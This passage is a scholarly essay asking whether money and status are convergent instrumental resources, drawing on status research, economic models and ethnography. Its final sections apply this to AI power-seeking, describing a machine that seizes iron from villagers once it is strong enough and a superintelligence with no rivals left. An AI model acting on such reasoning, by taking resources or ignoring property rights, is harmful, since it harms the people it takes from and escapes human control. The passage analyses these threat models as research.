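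Rawls's claim about income and wealth assumes a society with markets. His last statement of the theory, *Justice as Fairness* (2001), describes them as "all-purpose means (having an exchange value)", and they have exchange value only where people exchange things. He was writing about modern democracies, and both of the economic systems he thought could be just, a property-owning democracy and a liberal form of socialism, use markets. The assumption therefore fits the societies he had in mind, but the claim does not carry over to every society. Brass rods, for example, were not an all-purpose means for a hungry Tiv farmer, nor was money in a bank account for a Soviet factory.

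We could define wealth more broadly, as people's command over useful things, however they get it. Wealth would then include a Soviet official's right to a flat and a car, or a Lele elder's say over marriages. Wealth in this sense is useful in any society, but much of it is not money, and its owner may not be able to exchange it for anything else.

Even in a market society, the usefulness of extra income depends on how much is for sale. Rawls himself would not let citizens sell their basic liberties, and he wanted to stop the rich from turning wealth into political power. If a country also provided housing, schooling and medical care to everyone on equal terms, and let nobody buy more, an extra thousand pounds would advance fewer plans of life there than in a country that sold all three.

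## Status: rank that others agree to honour

When something scarce is not for sale, such as a front pew in a church or a seat on a university board, people need another way to decide who gets it. They may use a queue, a lottery or a judgement of need, but they often go by rank. Status can therefore help people get things that money cannot buy.

Rank gives someone status only if it changes how the group treats them. Listing a town's residents by height ranks them, but tall people gain no status unless others treat them better for being tall. Because each ranking belongs to a particular group, a person can rank high in one group and low in another, like a bishop who is the weakest player in his tennis club.

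### Prestige, dominance and office

In *The evolution of prestige*, Henrich and Gil-White (2001) distinguish rank based on prestige, which is deference that people give freely, from rank based on dominance, which rests on force or the threat of it. They trace prestige to learning. People who copied the most successful members of their group did better than people who copied just anyone. To copy well, they had to spend time near the person, so they offered deference in return for company. Newcomers could then work out whom to copy by seeing who already had admirers. This would explain why people seek out someone with prestige but tend to avoid someone dominant.

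Cheng, Tracy and colleagues (2013), in *Two Ways to the Top*, looked for both kinds of rank among 191 students in 36 groups of strangers. Each group had 20 minutes to agree on how useful 15 items would be after a crash landing on the moon. The students then rated one another on statements such as "I'm afraid of him/her" and "I respect and admire him/her". Those who scored high on either fear or respect had more influence over the group's answer, but other members liked only those they respected. The dominance in this study was mild, because strangers can do each other little harm in 20 minutes.

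Some psychologists doubt that coercion does much to raise anyone's rank among human adults. In a survey across several large societies, people rated the ability and inclination to harm others as having little or no effect on social influence. Zeng, Cheng and Henrich reply in *Dominance in Humans* that the survey's wording and some of its translations made people think of reputation when they should have been thinking of influence of any kind.

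A judge whom nobody admires or personally fears lacks prestige and dominance, but she still has rank because she holds an office. An office is a position whose holder has certain rights and duties because people collectively accept that she has them. In Searle's terms, it is a status function, like a banknote's function as money. He argues that these rights and duties give other people reasons to act whether or not they feel like it. A group can create something like an office without a formal rule, as when friends treat Sally as the boss by refusing to decide anything until she arrives. Hindriks, in *Restructuring Searle's Making the Social World*, thinks Searle exaggerates the role of language in creating institutions but agrees that they depend on collective acceptance.

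One person can have all three kinds of rank. An office often gives its holder control over rewards and punishments, so people may come to fear the holder as well. Henry Ford II, who ran the Ford Motor Company after the Second World War, combined office and fear. Cheng and colleagues recall that he would remind subordinates who questioned him that his name was on the building.

### When others stop agreeing

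A bully keeps his position even when his victims decide he doesn't deserve it, because he can still hurt them. A person with prestige loses some of it whenever someone stops admiring him, even though he still has the skill that earned it. An office can survive a few dissenters. If one man rejects a judge's authority, bailiffs will still enforce the judge's orders against him. But the office ends when enough people, including the bailiffs, stop accepting it.

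Dominance is therefore the only one of the three that can work without agreement, and only on a small scale. One man can frighten a few others alone, but to frighten a country he needs soldiers and police who accept his orders. Searle observes that dictators look all-powerful from outside but are desperately insecure, because they constantly fear subversion from within. Even in a small group, victims can combine against a bully. Zeng and colleagues describe how hunter-gatherers deal with aggressive members, starting with criticism and ridicule and going as far as execution. Language lets them plan together, and weapons such as poisoned arrows let weaker people kill a stronger one at less risk to themselves.

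Harry McNish, the ship's carpenter, tested Shackleton's authority in this way on the ice in December 1915. He refused to keep hauling and argued that the crew's duty to obey had ended when the ship was lost. Ordinarily he would have been right, but the men had signed articles that also covered work on shore. Accounts differ on whether Shackleton read him the articles, which would have been an appeal to his office, or threatened to shoot him, which would have been dominance. McNish gave in, probably partly because the other men still respected Shackleton and kept following him.

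### A model in which nobody wants rank for itself

Cole, Mailath and Postlewaite (1992), in *Social Norms, Savings Behavior, and Growth*, treat status as a ranking that determines how well a person does in getting things that markets do not allocate. The 1991 working paper with the same title lists a respectful audience and the cemetery plot with the best view among these things. They model marriage partly because it needs less explanation than something like invitations to the White House, where a model would have to explain why the host gives them away when people would pay for them.

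The people in the model care about what they and their descendants consume, not about rank itself. Each man inherits some capital. Each woman has some amount of a good that she cannot sell or store, and that she and her husband enjoy together. A couple decides how much capital to consume and how much to leave to their son. To keep the mathematics simple, only sons inherit, and parents consider only their sons' welfare. Other things equal, every man prefers a wife with more of the good, and every woman prefers a richer husband. The men propose, and each woman accepts the proposal she likes best.

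A social norm in this model has two parts, a rule for ranking men and a rule for who should marry whom. Cole and colleagues concentrate on two norms that can be equilibria, so that nobody gains by being the only one to break them:

- **Rank by wealth.** The richest man has the highest rank and marries the woman with the most of the good, the second richest marries the woman with the second most, and so on.
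- **Inherited rank.** A man has the same rank as his father, however rich he is, and should marry the woman whose position matches his. If he marries anyone else, his son and all later men in the family drop to the lowest rank.

In an invented village, five men have wealth of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and five women have 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units of the other good. Family rank happens to follow wealth at the start, so both norms lead to the same marriages, and the man with 6 would marry the woman with 6. Before he marries, he can raise his wealth to 11 through extra work that he dislikes as much as losing 7 units.

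| His choice and the norm | His wealth | What his partner has | Cost of the work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra work, either norm | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| Extra work, rank by wealth | 11 | 10 | 7 | 14 |
| Extra work, inherited rank | 11 | 6 | 7 | 10 |

If rank depends on wealth, the work makes him the richest man in the village and gets him a partner with 10 instead of 6, so it is worth doing. If he inherits his rank, the extra wealth doesn't get him a better partner, and the 5 extra units he could spend wouldn't make up for the work.

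He has the same tastes and the same opportunity in every row. If two such villages differed only in their rule for ranking men, a visitor might still conclude that the men in one were ambitious and the men in the other were lazy. Cole and colleagues wanted to show that countries could grow at different rates for this sort of reason, even if their people were equally thrifty by nature.

The extra work is worthwhile for the man with 6 only if the others do not respond. Once he has overtaken them, the men with 8 and 10 can expect partners with 6 and 8. The man with 8 then gains by doing the same extra work, and once he has done it, so does the man with 10. Their wealth is now 11, 13 and 15, so all three are back in their original order with their original partners. Each has done work that cost him 7 to gain 5 units of wealth. In *Class Systems and the Enforcement of Social Norms* (1996), the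 same economists describe this competition as essentially a prisoners' dilemma, a situation in which each person gains by a choice that leaves everyone worse off if they all make it.

In the full model too, when rank goes by wealth, nearly every family saves more than it would if savings had no effect on marriage, but no family moves up or down the ranking. The poorest family doesn't save extra, since its son will marry last anyway. Even families that start with equal wealth become unequal, because any of them could break a tie by saving slightly more. When men inherit their rank instead, families save only for what they and their descendants will consume.

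### Why a woman would refuse the richer man

Inherited rank would soon stop mattering if the woman with 10 accepted the man with 11. In the model, she has no loyalty to tradition and refuses him only because of what would happen to her sons.

Let V(x) be the value to a family, over all generations, of starting with a fortune of x. Let β be the weight people give to each generation relative to the one before. Suppose a woman has j units of the good, and the norm assigns her a husband with fortune k. If she marries him, her son, grandson and so on will each marry a woman who also has j, so she can expect

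V(k) + j + βj + β²j + … = V(k) + j/(1 − β).

If she marries a richer man with fortune L, she and her husband still enjoy j, but the later men in the family marry women who have none of the good. She can then expect V(L) + j, so she should accept him only if

V(L) − V(k) > βj/(1 − β).

The left side is what she gains from his larger fortune, and the right side is what her descendants lose.

In the village, the lowest-ranked man's partner has 2 units rather than zero, so if the woman with 10 accepted the man with 11, each later generation would lose 8 units. If β is one half, she values these losses at 8 in total. If we count wealth unit for unit, the man with 11 offers her only 1 more than the husband the norm assigns her, and he would need more than 18 to change her mind. The woman with 8 would also refuse him, because she would gain 3 and lose 6. But if people gave each generation a tenth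 of the weight of the one before, the loss to the woman with 10 would shrink to about 0.9, and she would accept him.

The punishment also works badly on people who have little to lose. The lowest-ranked man loses nothing by breaking the norm, since his sons cannot fall any further. With β again at one half, the woman with 4 would lose only 2 by marrying him, so she would accept him if he managed to save more than 6. Cole and colleagues prove that inherited rank can still hold throughout a society if its members are patient enough and wealth at the bottom is so spread out that a poor man can't save enough to tempt anyone above him. But they acknowledge that a family that oversaved for enough generations might eventually be rich enough to gain by breaking the norm.

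They also describe a mixed arrangement that avoids the problem at the bottom. Families above a certain rank marry one another at random and expel any family that breaks the rules, while families below it compete by wealth. The lower families save so much more that, under some assumptions, all but those with nothing eventually become richer than the upper families, who still refuse to marry them.

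Inherited rank, like fiat money, would unravel if everyone knew when the end would come. A woman in the last generation has no descendants to protect, so she would marry the richest man who proposed. Her parents' generation would then have no reason to fear a loss of rank for their sons, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier generation. Ranking by wealth doesn't have this problem, because a woman who accepts the richest man is already doing what is best for her.

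In *Social Assets*, Mailath and Postlewaite (2006) use the term "social assets" for attributes that have value only because of a society's institutions. Inherited rank, for example, produces nothing, and a man from the highest-ranked family could not use it to find a better partner if he moved to a village that ranked men by wealth.

The model does not explain why a society has one norm rather than the other. It implies that rank matters little where people care little about what rank allocates. If the women in the village had almost equal amounts of the good, nobody would work much harder to marry one rather than another.

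### A use for rank or a taste for it

People may want status partly for its own sake. Postlewaite (1997), in *The Social Basis of Interdependent Preferences*, grants that the evolutionary case for some innate concern with rank is compelling. High-ranking apes usually get better access to food and mates. A female who mates with a high-ranking male gains a stronger protector, and her sons may inherit whatever earned their father his rank. Evolution would then favour females who notice rank and males who try to raise theirs. This concern with rank could last long after it stopped being useful, like the taste for sweet food that people acquired when food was scarce.

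Research on infants fits part of this account. Zeng and colleagues report that infants as young as six to ten months use size and strength to predict who will give way to whom. This suggests people are born ready to recognise rank, but it does not show that they are born wanting it.

Postlewaite nevertheless argues that economists should usually treat concern with rank as instrumental. If they can add any taste to a model, they can explain any behavior by assuming people have a taste for it, so the model rules nothing out. This is a good reason to prefer instrumental explanations, but it is not evidence about what people want.

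His other arguments are more informative. Evolution may have made people care about being strong or clever, but it is unlikely to have made them want the most advanced university degrees. He suggests that academic success would bring less status in a society where the cleverest people chose military careers than in one where they became doctors and professors. So even if people are born wanting rank, they have to learn what brings it in their society.

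The rewards of rank also vary. Postlewaite contrasts rank with hamburgers. A neurobiologist might say that people who want hamburgers really want a certain pattern of brain activity, but economists can treat the hamburger itself as what people want because the link between the food and the pleasure is fairly stable. The link between rank and its rewards differs between societies, and even a change in tax law can alter it by changing how wealth is distributed.

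He also considers an intermediate case, in which parents teach their children to want rank. The parents may care only about how well their children will live, but worry that the children won't see how much depends on getting ahead, or will see it and still prefer leisure. The children then grow up wanting rank for its own sake, as they would if the taste were innate. But parents can stop teaching it when circumstances change, so the taste can disappear within a generation.

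These possibilities have different consequences when rank stops being useful. Suppose the village that ranked men by wealth began to choose marriage partners by lottery, though everyone still knew who was richest. A man who had wanted to be the richest only to marry well would stop doing the extra work at once. A man with an innate taste for rank might carry on, and his children might inherit the taste. A man whose parents had taught him to want rank might carry on too, but he could teach his own children to want something else.

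People may seek status partly because of a taste that evolved when rank brought more than it does now. The effort they put into gaining status is therefore a poorer measure of its usefulness to them than field evidence of what high rank brings. An agent without this evolutionary history, such as an AI competing for office in an experiment, would have reason to seek rank only where rank helped it get something else, unless its training had given it a similar taste.

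## How far status carries from one group to another

The claim that status is useful everywhere can mean that high rank helps people in every society, or that someone who has rank in one society can use it in others. The first could be true without the second if each person's rank helped only among those who recognised it. Similarly, speaking the local language is useful in every country, but someone who speaks only Finnish will find it little use in Peru. There is much better evidence that rank helps people in every society than that they can use it in other societies.

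### Rank and reproduction in 33 societies

*Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) provides the broadest field evidence. It combined 288 statistical results from 46 studies of people who lived by foraging, gardening, herding or farming. Each result related a measure of men's status (strength or size, hunting skill, wealth, or political influence) to a measure of reproductive success, such as the number of wives or surviving children.

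Men of higher status had greater reproductive success on average. The correlation was 0.19 (95 per cent interval 0.09 to 0.31), so differences in status account for about 4 per cent of the variation in reproductive success.

The correlation was about the same among foragers (0.18), gardeners (0.17) and farmers (0.18), even though many foragers discourage inequality, which might be expected to reduce what status brings them. It was 0.29 among herders, but that figure rests on only 15 results, and the differences between the groups were not significant. The measure of status that researchers used also made little difference.

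Marriage rules made more difference. In this table, a higher number means a stronger link between a man's status and a good outcome for him.

| Outcome | Where some men have several wives | Where men have one wife |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving children | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Children born | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mating success, such as number of partners or early marriage | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Survival of his children | 0.08 | 0.01 |
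| Wife's health, productivity or short gaps between births | 0.00 | 0.15 |

A high-ranking man could thus expect some reproductive benefit under either rule, but the kind of benefit differed. Monogamy limited how many wives he could have, and he tended instead to marry a healthier or more productive woman. *Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals*, which compared 90 human populations, is consistent with this. Inequality in the number of offspring hardly varied with how people made their living. The researchers took this as a sign that norms favouring monogamy limit reproductive inequality where wealth is unequal.

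These correlations do not show that deference caused the benefits. A strong hunter may have more surviving children because he brings home more meat. Von Rueden and Jaeggi acknowledge that only political influence comes close to measuring status itself, and that the others are traits that tend to earn it. They also included indirect measures, such as wealth, when the original researchers had linked them to status in the society they studied. The similar results across societies are less surprising because the measures already reflected local standards.

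The average also combines results that sometimes differ sharply. The Yanomamö and the Waorani are both Amazonian gardeners with similar politics, but only among the Yanomamö did warriors have more surviving children than other men. Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, political influence went with reproductive success in some villages but not others, depending on their distance from the market town.

These results all come from comparing men with others in their own society, so they don't show how a Yanomamö warrior would fare among the Waorani. The analysis also measures reproduction, which is only one of the things a man might want, and it leaves out women's status.

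### Wanting status and earning it

People seem to want status too, whatever their culture, gender, age or personality. Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015) reached this conclusion in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, a review of research from several disciplines. People watch their standing closely, prefer groups in which they rank higher, and react strongly to threats to their rank. Their well-being and health also appear to depend on how much others respect them.

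Anderson and colleagues define status as respect, admiration and voluntary deference, which is close to prestige and excludes dominance. This definition helps them answer the objection that money and power predict happiness only weakly, since a rich or powerful person may get little respect from others. But it also means their conclusion doesn't cover every kind of rank.

According to the review, people of high status get better access to scarce resources, more influence over joint decisions and release from some obligations. These rewards would help with many different goals. They are better evidence that status is useful than the desire for it is, since people may want status for its own sake.

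But those rewards come from a particular group, and groups value different things. Anderson and colleagues explain that people defer to those who seem able and willing to help them reach their goals, so athletic skill earns more respect in a sports team than among engineers. A sociologist who studied a university research group in the 1950s found that status there depended mainly on technical skill and was unrelated to income. Where income does earn respect, it has to be higher than the incomes of the people nearby, so a family can lose rank by moving to a richer street even if it has as much money as before.

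The skills that earn rank can also change within a society. According to *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project*, Tsimane men gain prestige through leadership, oratory and hunting, but also through newer skills that help them deal with markets and town life. High-status men receive support from allies and deference from rivals, though others do not give them more food. An excellent hunter who could not deal with traders would presumably have ranked higher among his neighbours before the market mattered.

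### Groups that punish boasting

In some groups, people who claim high rank tend to lose support. In *Eating Christmas in the Kalahari*, Lee (1969) describes learning this from the Ju/'hoansi, foragers in southern Africa whom outsiders then called the !Kung. To thank them for a year's help with his research, Lee bought an enormous ox for a Christmas feast. For days, people told him it was a bag of bones and that the guests might fight over the little meat it had. When they cut it open, the fat was about two inches thick, and everyone but Lee collapsed with laughter.

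They treated their own hunters the same way. A man who had killed something big was supposed to come home and say he had seen almost nothing. As they carried the meat, his companions would complain that he had wasted their day. A hunter named Tomazo explained that a young man who kills a lot of meat begins to think of himself as a chief and of others as his servants, and that his pride may one day lead him to kill somebody. By insulting the meat, he said, "we cool his heart and make him gentle".

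Wiessner (2005), in *Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen*, measured how common such criticism was in 308 conversations from 1974, 1996 and 1997. People criticised someone in 56 per cent of them and praised someone in 7 per cent. In all 29 cases of what she calls big-shot behaviour, three or more people joined in the criticism. Two men kept up the behaviour after people had mocked them. One left for a few weeks after people refused to share meat with him, and the other slaughtered one of his few cows and gave the meat away.

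The percentages are rough, because Wiessner did not choose the conversations at random and one offence could lead to several of them. But her notes record what happened afterwards, which an anecdote about a single feast cannot show.

In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (Boehm, Barclay and colleagues, 1993), Boehm argues that many small societies have a hierarchy in which followers jointly dominate their leaders. One of his examples is a leader of the Yaruro in South America whose own people killed him for making private deals with outsiders. In *Conflict and the Evolution of Social Control*, Boehm (2000) adds that humans are naturally inclined to form hierarchies, so a band stays equal only if its members keep working at it. Once bands settle in one place, they often become less strict about equality, and chiefs may emerge.

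Rank was still useful among the Ju/'hoansi. They regarded about a quarter of the adults in Wiessner's study as strong, usually because they were good at hunting, healing, music or settling disputes. These people were criticised about twice as often as average adults, yet they kept their reputations. People considered weak usually married late, and unproductive or stingy people had fewer partners for exchanging gifts. Skilled people could therefore gain respect and benefit from it, as long as they did not try to give orders. Some of the strong deliberately made fools of themselves so that others would keep treating them as equals.

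Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025) reach a similar view in *Egalitarianism is not Equality*, which reviews the evidence on many such societies. They find inequality even in supposedly equal groups, including in leadership and social connections. They argue that people put others down mainly to protect their own status, autonomy and access to resources. A group that mocks its best hunter may therefore care about status as much as one that honours him.

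The strength of these sanctions varies between groups. In *Fiercely Egalitarian*, Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues (2025) coded descriptions of four African peoples. Norms of equality and the sanctions behind them appeared in 72 per cent of the relevant paragraphs about the Mbuti, 48 per cent for the Hadza, 45 per cent for the San (who include the Ju/'hoansi) and 30 per cent for the Okiek. The Okiek inherit beehives and livestock, and can build up wealth. The percentages depend on what ethnographers chose to write down, and these four peoples are not a representative sample of foragers. Some foragers elsewhere had chiefs and clear social ranks.

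Thomson and colleagues also describe Mbuti men who represented their bands in dealings with neighbouring villagers. The villagers might take such a man for a chief, but he had no authority in his band and often played the clown when he visited the village. If he tried to use his outside rank at home, his companions could ridicule or replace him. Wiessner suggests that equality also makes it easier for foragers to visit one another, because separate hierarchies are hard to combine. If both groups had hierarchies, a visitor with a high rank at home would have to find a place in the hosts' ranking, and the hosts might not agree on which.

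### How rank carries over to new tasks

Within a society, rank often gives people influence over matters unrelated to the skill that earned it. In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Torrance gave American bomber crews problems that had nothing to do with flying. When a pilot had the right answer, he nearly always persuaded the crew to accept it. When a gunner, who ranked below the pilot, had the right answer, he was much more likely to fail to persuade them.

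The sociologists Joseph Berger, Bernard Cohen and Morris Zelditch explained such results in *Status Characteristics and Social Interaction* (1972). A status characteristic is a trait, such as occupation, education, race or sex, whose forms people value unequally. When people work together on a task they want to do well, they look for clues to who is likely to be good at it. If they differ on a status characteristic, they tend to expect more from the person with the more valued form of it, unless something shows that the trait is irrelevant. They then ask that person for ideas, judge the ideas more favourably and give way in disagreements. The extra influence makes the person look more competent, which seems to confirm the expectation. Sociologists call this process status generalisation.

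In an experiment published in 1968, James Moore tested whether status carries over to a task that few people could have had views about. Students at a two-year college judged whether black or white covered more of a pattern of rectangles. Each student saw what she believed was her partner's answer before giving her own final one, and Moore controlled these answers so that the partner usually seemed to disagree. Students changed their answers more often if they thought the partner went to Stanford University than if they thought she was still at high school, even though a Stanford education does not train people for this task.

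Berger and other colleagues later proposed a rule for combining several traits. Each favourable trait has a strength between 0 and 1, and two traits of strengths a and b together have a strength of

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).

If two favourable traits each have a strength of 0.18, their combined strength is 0.33, slightly less than double. Unfavourable traits combine in the same way, and the person's standing is the difference between the two totals. So a professor who is also a countess gains less from the second distinction than from the first, and a respected qualification can offset only part of the effect of belonging to a group that others look down on.

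This kind of transfer depends on what other people believe, and it can stop when they learn more. In an experiment published in 1972, Elizabeth Cohen and Susan Roper taught black schoolboys in the United States to build a radio. Mixed groups of black and white boys then played a game that required joint decisions, a kind of task that white boys had tended to dominate. Training the black boys was not enough to give them equal influence. Their influence became more equal when they had also taught the white boys to build the radio, which changed what the white boys expected of them.

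Through status generalisation, a person can keep their rank in a new group as well as on a new task, but only if the members of the new group value the same trait. For example, when a Stanford student joins an American committee, the other members may listen to her on subjects she knows little about, but they would have no reason to if they had never heard of Stanford.

### Conversion between kinds of capital

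The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu studied how people turn one advantage into another. In *The Forms of Capital* (1986), he distinguishes three kinds of capital. Economic capital is money and property. Social capital is the help a person can get through lasting connections and group membership. Cultural capital includes knowledge, manners and taste, objects such as books and paintings, and educational qualifications. Any of these also brings status when others recognise it as a legitimate reason for respect.

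Convertibility, the ease with which one resource can be turned into another, varies a good deal among Bourdieu's three kinds of capital. A rich man can buy a painting in an afternoon, but he has to spend time learning to talk well about it himself. A family can convert money into cultural capital by letting a child study for years without earning. Connections also take time to build, because a friendship begun on the day someone needs a favour will probably not get him the favour.

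Institutions affect the rate at which status converts into money. Bourdieu's main example is the academic qualification. A self-taught engineer may know as much as a graduate, but an employer can always ask him to prove it. The graduate has a certificate that employers and the state already accept, and salary scales may set a particular wage for it. If universities award many more degrees but the number of suitable jobs doesn't keep up, each degree is worth less in the job market, though its holder knows as much as before. A doctor who moves to a country that does not recognise her licence loses more, since she cannot earn a doctor's income there until a licensing body approves her.

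What earns status also differs between countries. For *Money, Morals, and Manners* (1992), the sociologist Michèle Lamont interviewed 160 upper-middle-class men in France and the United States about the people they looked up to and down on. The French men gave more weight to culture and refinement, while the Americans gave more to financial success. A man with refined taste and a modest salary would therefore tend to be more admired in Paris than in Indianapolis.

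Later research suggests that some conversions are weaker than Bourdieu's account implies. In 2011, the sociologist Mads Meier Jæger compared American siblings to separate the effect of cultural capital, such as visits to museums, from the effects of the background that siblings share. Cultural capital still raised children's test scores, but by less than earlier studies had reported. Some of the effect in those studies probably came from having richer or better-educated parents.

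### Money and status as instruments

Bourdieu called all of these advantages capital, but status lacks several of the properties that make money convenient.

| | Money | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | The owner can hand it to anyone | The holder can recommend someone or pass on a title, but others decide whom to respect |
| Storage | It keeps while the currency holds its value and the holding is secure | It lasts while people remember it and still value what earned it |
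| Divisibility | A buyer can pay an exact amount | Favours and deference have no exact price |
| Use among strangers | The seller needs to trust the money | The stranger needs to recognise the rank and be willing to honour it |

A person who transfers status does not necessarily lose it. When a famous scientist recommends a student, her reputation helps the student, and she keeps it unless the student does badly. If she gave the student £100, she would have £100 less. But selling rank openly can reduce its value. After the First World War, agents of the British prime minister David Lloyd George sold knighthoods for around £10,000. The buyers got real titles, but the more people knew about the sales, the less admiration a new title brought. Parliament banned the trade in 1925.

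Money and status are more alike than they seem in how well they keep their value over time. Inflation can destroy savings, while a reputation may outlast the currency of the country where someone earned it. A court can freeze a dissident's bank account but cannot make her admirers stop admiring her. Still, she cannot count on their respect lasting forty years, because they may die or change their minds, and younger people may never have heard of her.

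Status has no units, so it is awkward to use for small or precise exchanges. A senior official may be able to get his daughter a school place with a phone call, but he cannot exchange a measured amount of his rank for it. He may lose no rank at all, or he may owe the head teacher a favour of uncertain size, as with blat. This vagueness can be useful when open payment would offend someone or break the law, but it also makes planning harder, since he cannot work out beforehand how many such calls he can make.

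Money and status differ most among strangers, who will take a good banknote from anyone. To use status with strangers, people must first show that they have it, which is why armies have uniforms and universities issue diplomas. Strangers may accept these signs even when they are false. In 1906, an unemployed shoemaker named Wilhelm Voigt put on a second-hand Prussian captain's uniform, stopped some soldiers in Berlin and ordered them to follow him to the town hall of Köpenick. They had never seen him before, but they went with him because they had learned to obey captains. At the town hall he arrested the mayor and left with more than 3,500 marks from the treasury.

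Voigt's uniform and the marks would both have been much less useful in a Ju/'hoansi camp. But a traveller with marks could have changed them at a known rate into pounds or francs at a bank before leaving Germany. A real captain had no comparable way to exchange his rank for an equal one abroad. He would have depended on a foreign army's willingness to recognise his rank, or on finding people who admired Prussian officers.

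## Whether usefulness that depends on institutions counts as convergent

German marks were useful in Berlin but not in a Ju/'hoansi camp. To decide whether money and status are convergent, we therefore need a way to measure usefulness in each setting and a way to combine the results.

### Usefulness in one setting

To put a number on general usefulness, work out how much one more unit of the resource would raise the agent's chance of success with each goal on a list, then take the average. If P(g) is the chance of achieving goal g, the general usefulness of resource r in setting s is

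U(r, s) = average over all g of [P(g | s, one more unit of r) − P(g | s)].

For money, we can break this down further. Suppose each goal on the list fails for want of one thing, and one unit of money is the price of any of these things. The extra unit then secures the goal if the agent still has the money when it wants to spend it, if the thing is for sale, and if the seller takes the money. If these conditions are independent, the average gain is

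acceptability × purchasing range × security of holding.

By comparison, the energy in a charged battery supplies what is missing for 60 out of 100 goals. All the figures here are invented.

| Setting | Acceptability | Purchasing range | Security of holding | Usefulness of money | Usefulness of energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market society | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Rationed society | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
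| No other agents | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.60 |

Money is more useful than energy in the market society and less useful in the other two, although the agent and its goals are the same in all three. Most of the drop in the rationed society comes from the narrow purchasing range. With a range of 0.90, money there would score 0.65, still higher than energy. An agent that is alone has no risk of losing its money, but it can't spend it because there is nobody to buy from.

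The comparison between money and energy depends on how much of each we compare, since a bigger battery would help with more goals. One reasonable choice is to compare amounts that take the agent equal effort to get. The drop in money's usefulness to zero doesn't depend on this choice.

The table also assumes that the agent can't sell the battery. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that energy is useful partly because an agent can sell what it does not need. Suppose the battery sells for one unit of money. In the market society, the agent could then use it directly for 60 goals in 100 and sell it for the other 40. Its usefulness would rise to 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.84, or about 0.94, and energy would be more useful than money in all three settings. But the 0.34 added by selling depends on institutions as much as the usefulness of money does. It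 shrinks to 0.09 in the rationed society and to zero where there are no buyers.

The simple product treats the factors as independent, but sellers are less willing to take money that they may lose. It ignores changes in price, such as those in Russia in 1992. It also assumes that the agent will stay in one setting, so on this measure Crusoe has no reason to keep his coins. An average can hide large differences between agents. With a purchasing range of 0.30, an agent who wants food could buy everything it needs while one who wants a particular flat could buy nothing. For some goals, such as that of Schwartz's socialist, the gain from more money may even be negative.

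Status is harder to measure because it has no units. But we can ask similar questions about it: whether the people nearby recognise the rank, whether they give the agent anything because of it, whether that includes what the agent wants, and whether the rank will last. If nobody recognises the rank, it is useless whatever the other answers are.

### The argument

Bostrom's definition of a convergent value, which requires usefulness across goals and across situations, gives us the first premise of an argument.

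1. A resource is convergent only if it helps with a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.
2. Money helps only where others accept it, sell what the agent wants, and leave the money in its control. Status helps only where others recognise the rank and give something for it.
3. An agent could be in many situations where these conditions fail.
4. So money and status are not convergent across situations in general. They are convergent only within the class of settings that meet the conditions.

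The second premise has the most evidence for it. The Bully Mark, the Soviet factory's bank balance and the frozen Russian reserves each became far less useful to their holders when one condition failed, even though some of the other conditions had not changed.

The first premise is vague, because Bostrom doesn't say how wide a range has to be. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article on a reference site that covers AI alignment, suggests a test based on the goals that fairly short computer programs can express. A type of strategy is convergent if the best plan for at least 90 per cent of those goals seems to include it. The article calls the 90 per cent threshold arbitrary. The test also relies on our beliefs about the actual world, so a situation counts for more if we think it is likely.

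A neutral list of situations is harder to find than a neutral list of goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assigns probabilities to everything an agent might want, but knows of no natural way to assign them to every decision it might face. This is a problem for the third premise, because the share of situations in which money is useless depends on which situations we count.

We could avoid the problem by describing the strategy more broadly. As Arbital notes, "acquire resources" is much more likely to be convergent than a specific version such as mining with pickaxes. Getting money is also a specific way to acquire resources. An agent that sought whatever resources worked in its setting might seek money in the market society and batteries elsewhere. The broader claim is easier to defend, but we can't use it to predict which resources an agent will want until we know where the agent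 is.

### Replies to the argument

One reply to the third premise is that nearly all realistic settings have markets. Suppose an agent expects to be in the market society with probability p and otherwise to be alone. The expected usefulness of money is then 0.84p, which is more than energy's 0.60 if p is above about 0.72. An adult in Lyon or Lagos can be far more than 72% confident that she will find shops tomorrow, so for her money is about as convergent as anything can be.

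This reply shows that the class of suitable settings is large for people like her. Money's usefulness still depends on the conditions, and an agent can fail to meet them even in a country full of markets, as a child who has no right to make contracts often does. The reply is weakest for the agents that worry Bostrom most. A superintelligence with no rivals left would have nobody to buy from, so its p would be close to zero.

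An able agent might also create the institutions it needs. Prisoners of war set up a cigarette currency within weeks, and a state can launch a currency by demanding taxes in it. A group of settlers could take their money to an empty island and go on trading. But an agent alone cannot create a market, and one powerful enough to impose institutions on others may not need to trade with them.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) argue in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* that, in their model, an agent will trade only while it gains more by trading than by taking what it wants. For example, suppose a machine can get 10 tonnes of iron by trading with a village. It could seize 30 tonnes, but the fight would use up resources worth 25, leaving a net gain of 5, so it trades. If it grows strong enough to win using only 12 tonnes' worth, seizing the iron gains it 18, and it no longer needs money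 there unless it cares about the villagers or needs their cooperation later. Arbital similarly denies that respecting property rights is a convergent strategy for a machine that could make more paperclips by ignoring them.

Both arguments assume a great difference in power. Between rough equals, fighting usually causes heavy losses, and trade remains the better choice. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. These agents also have the least need for money.

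Another reply is that physical resources also depend on property rights when rivals might take them. This is right, so the table overstates the usefulness of energy. If batteries are only as secure as money, their usefulness falls to 0.59 in the market society and 0.48 in the rationed one. Some physical resources are also very hard to guard without a state. A company usually holds an oilfield by legal title, and can lose it if the government cancels the title.

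But the two kinds of resource depend on other people in different ways. To use a battery, an agent needs others not to take it. A lock may prevent that, even if thieves do not recognise the agent's ownership, and the agent does not need a lock if nobody else is around. To use money, the agent needs other people to supply something in exchange, so it cannot use money if it is alone.

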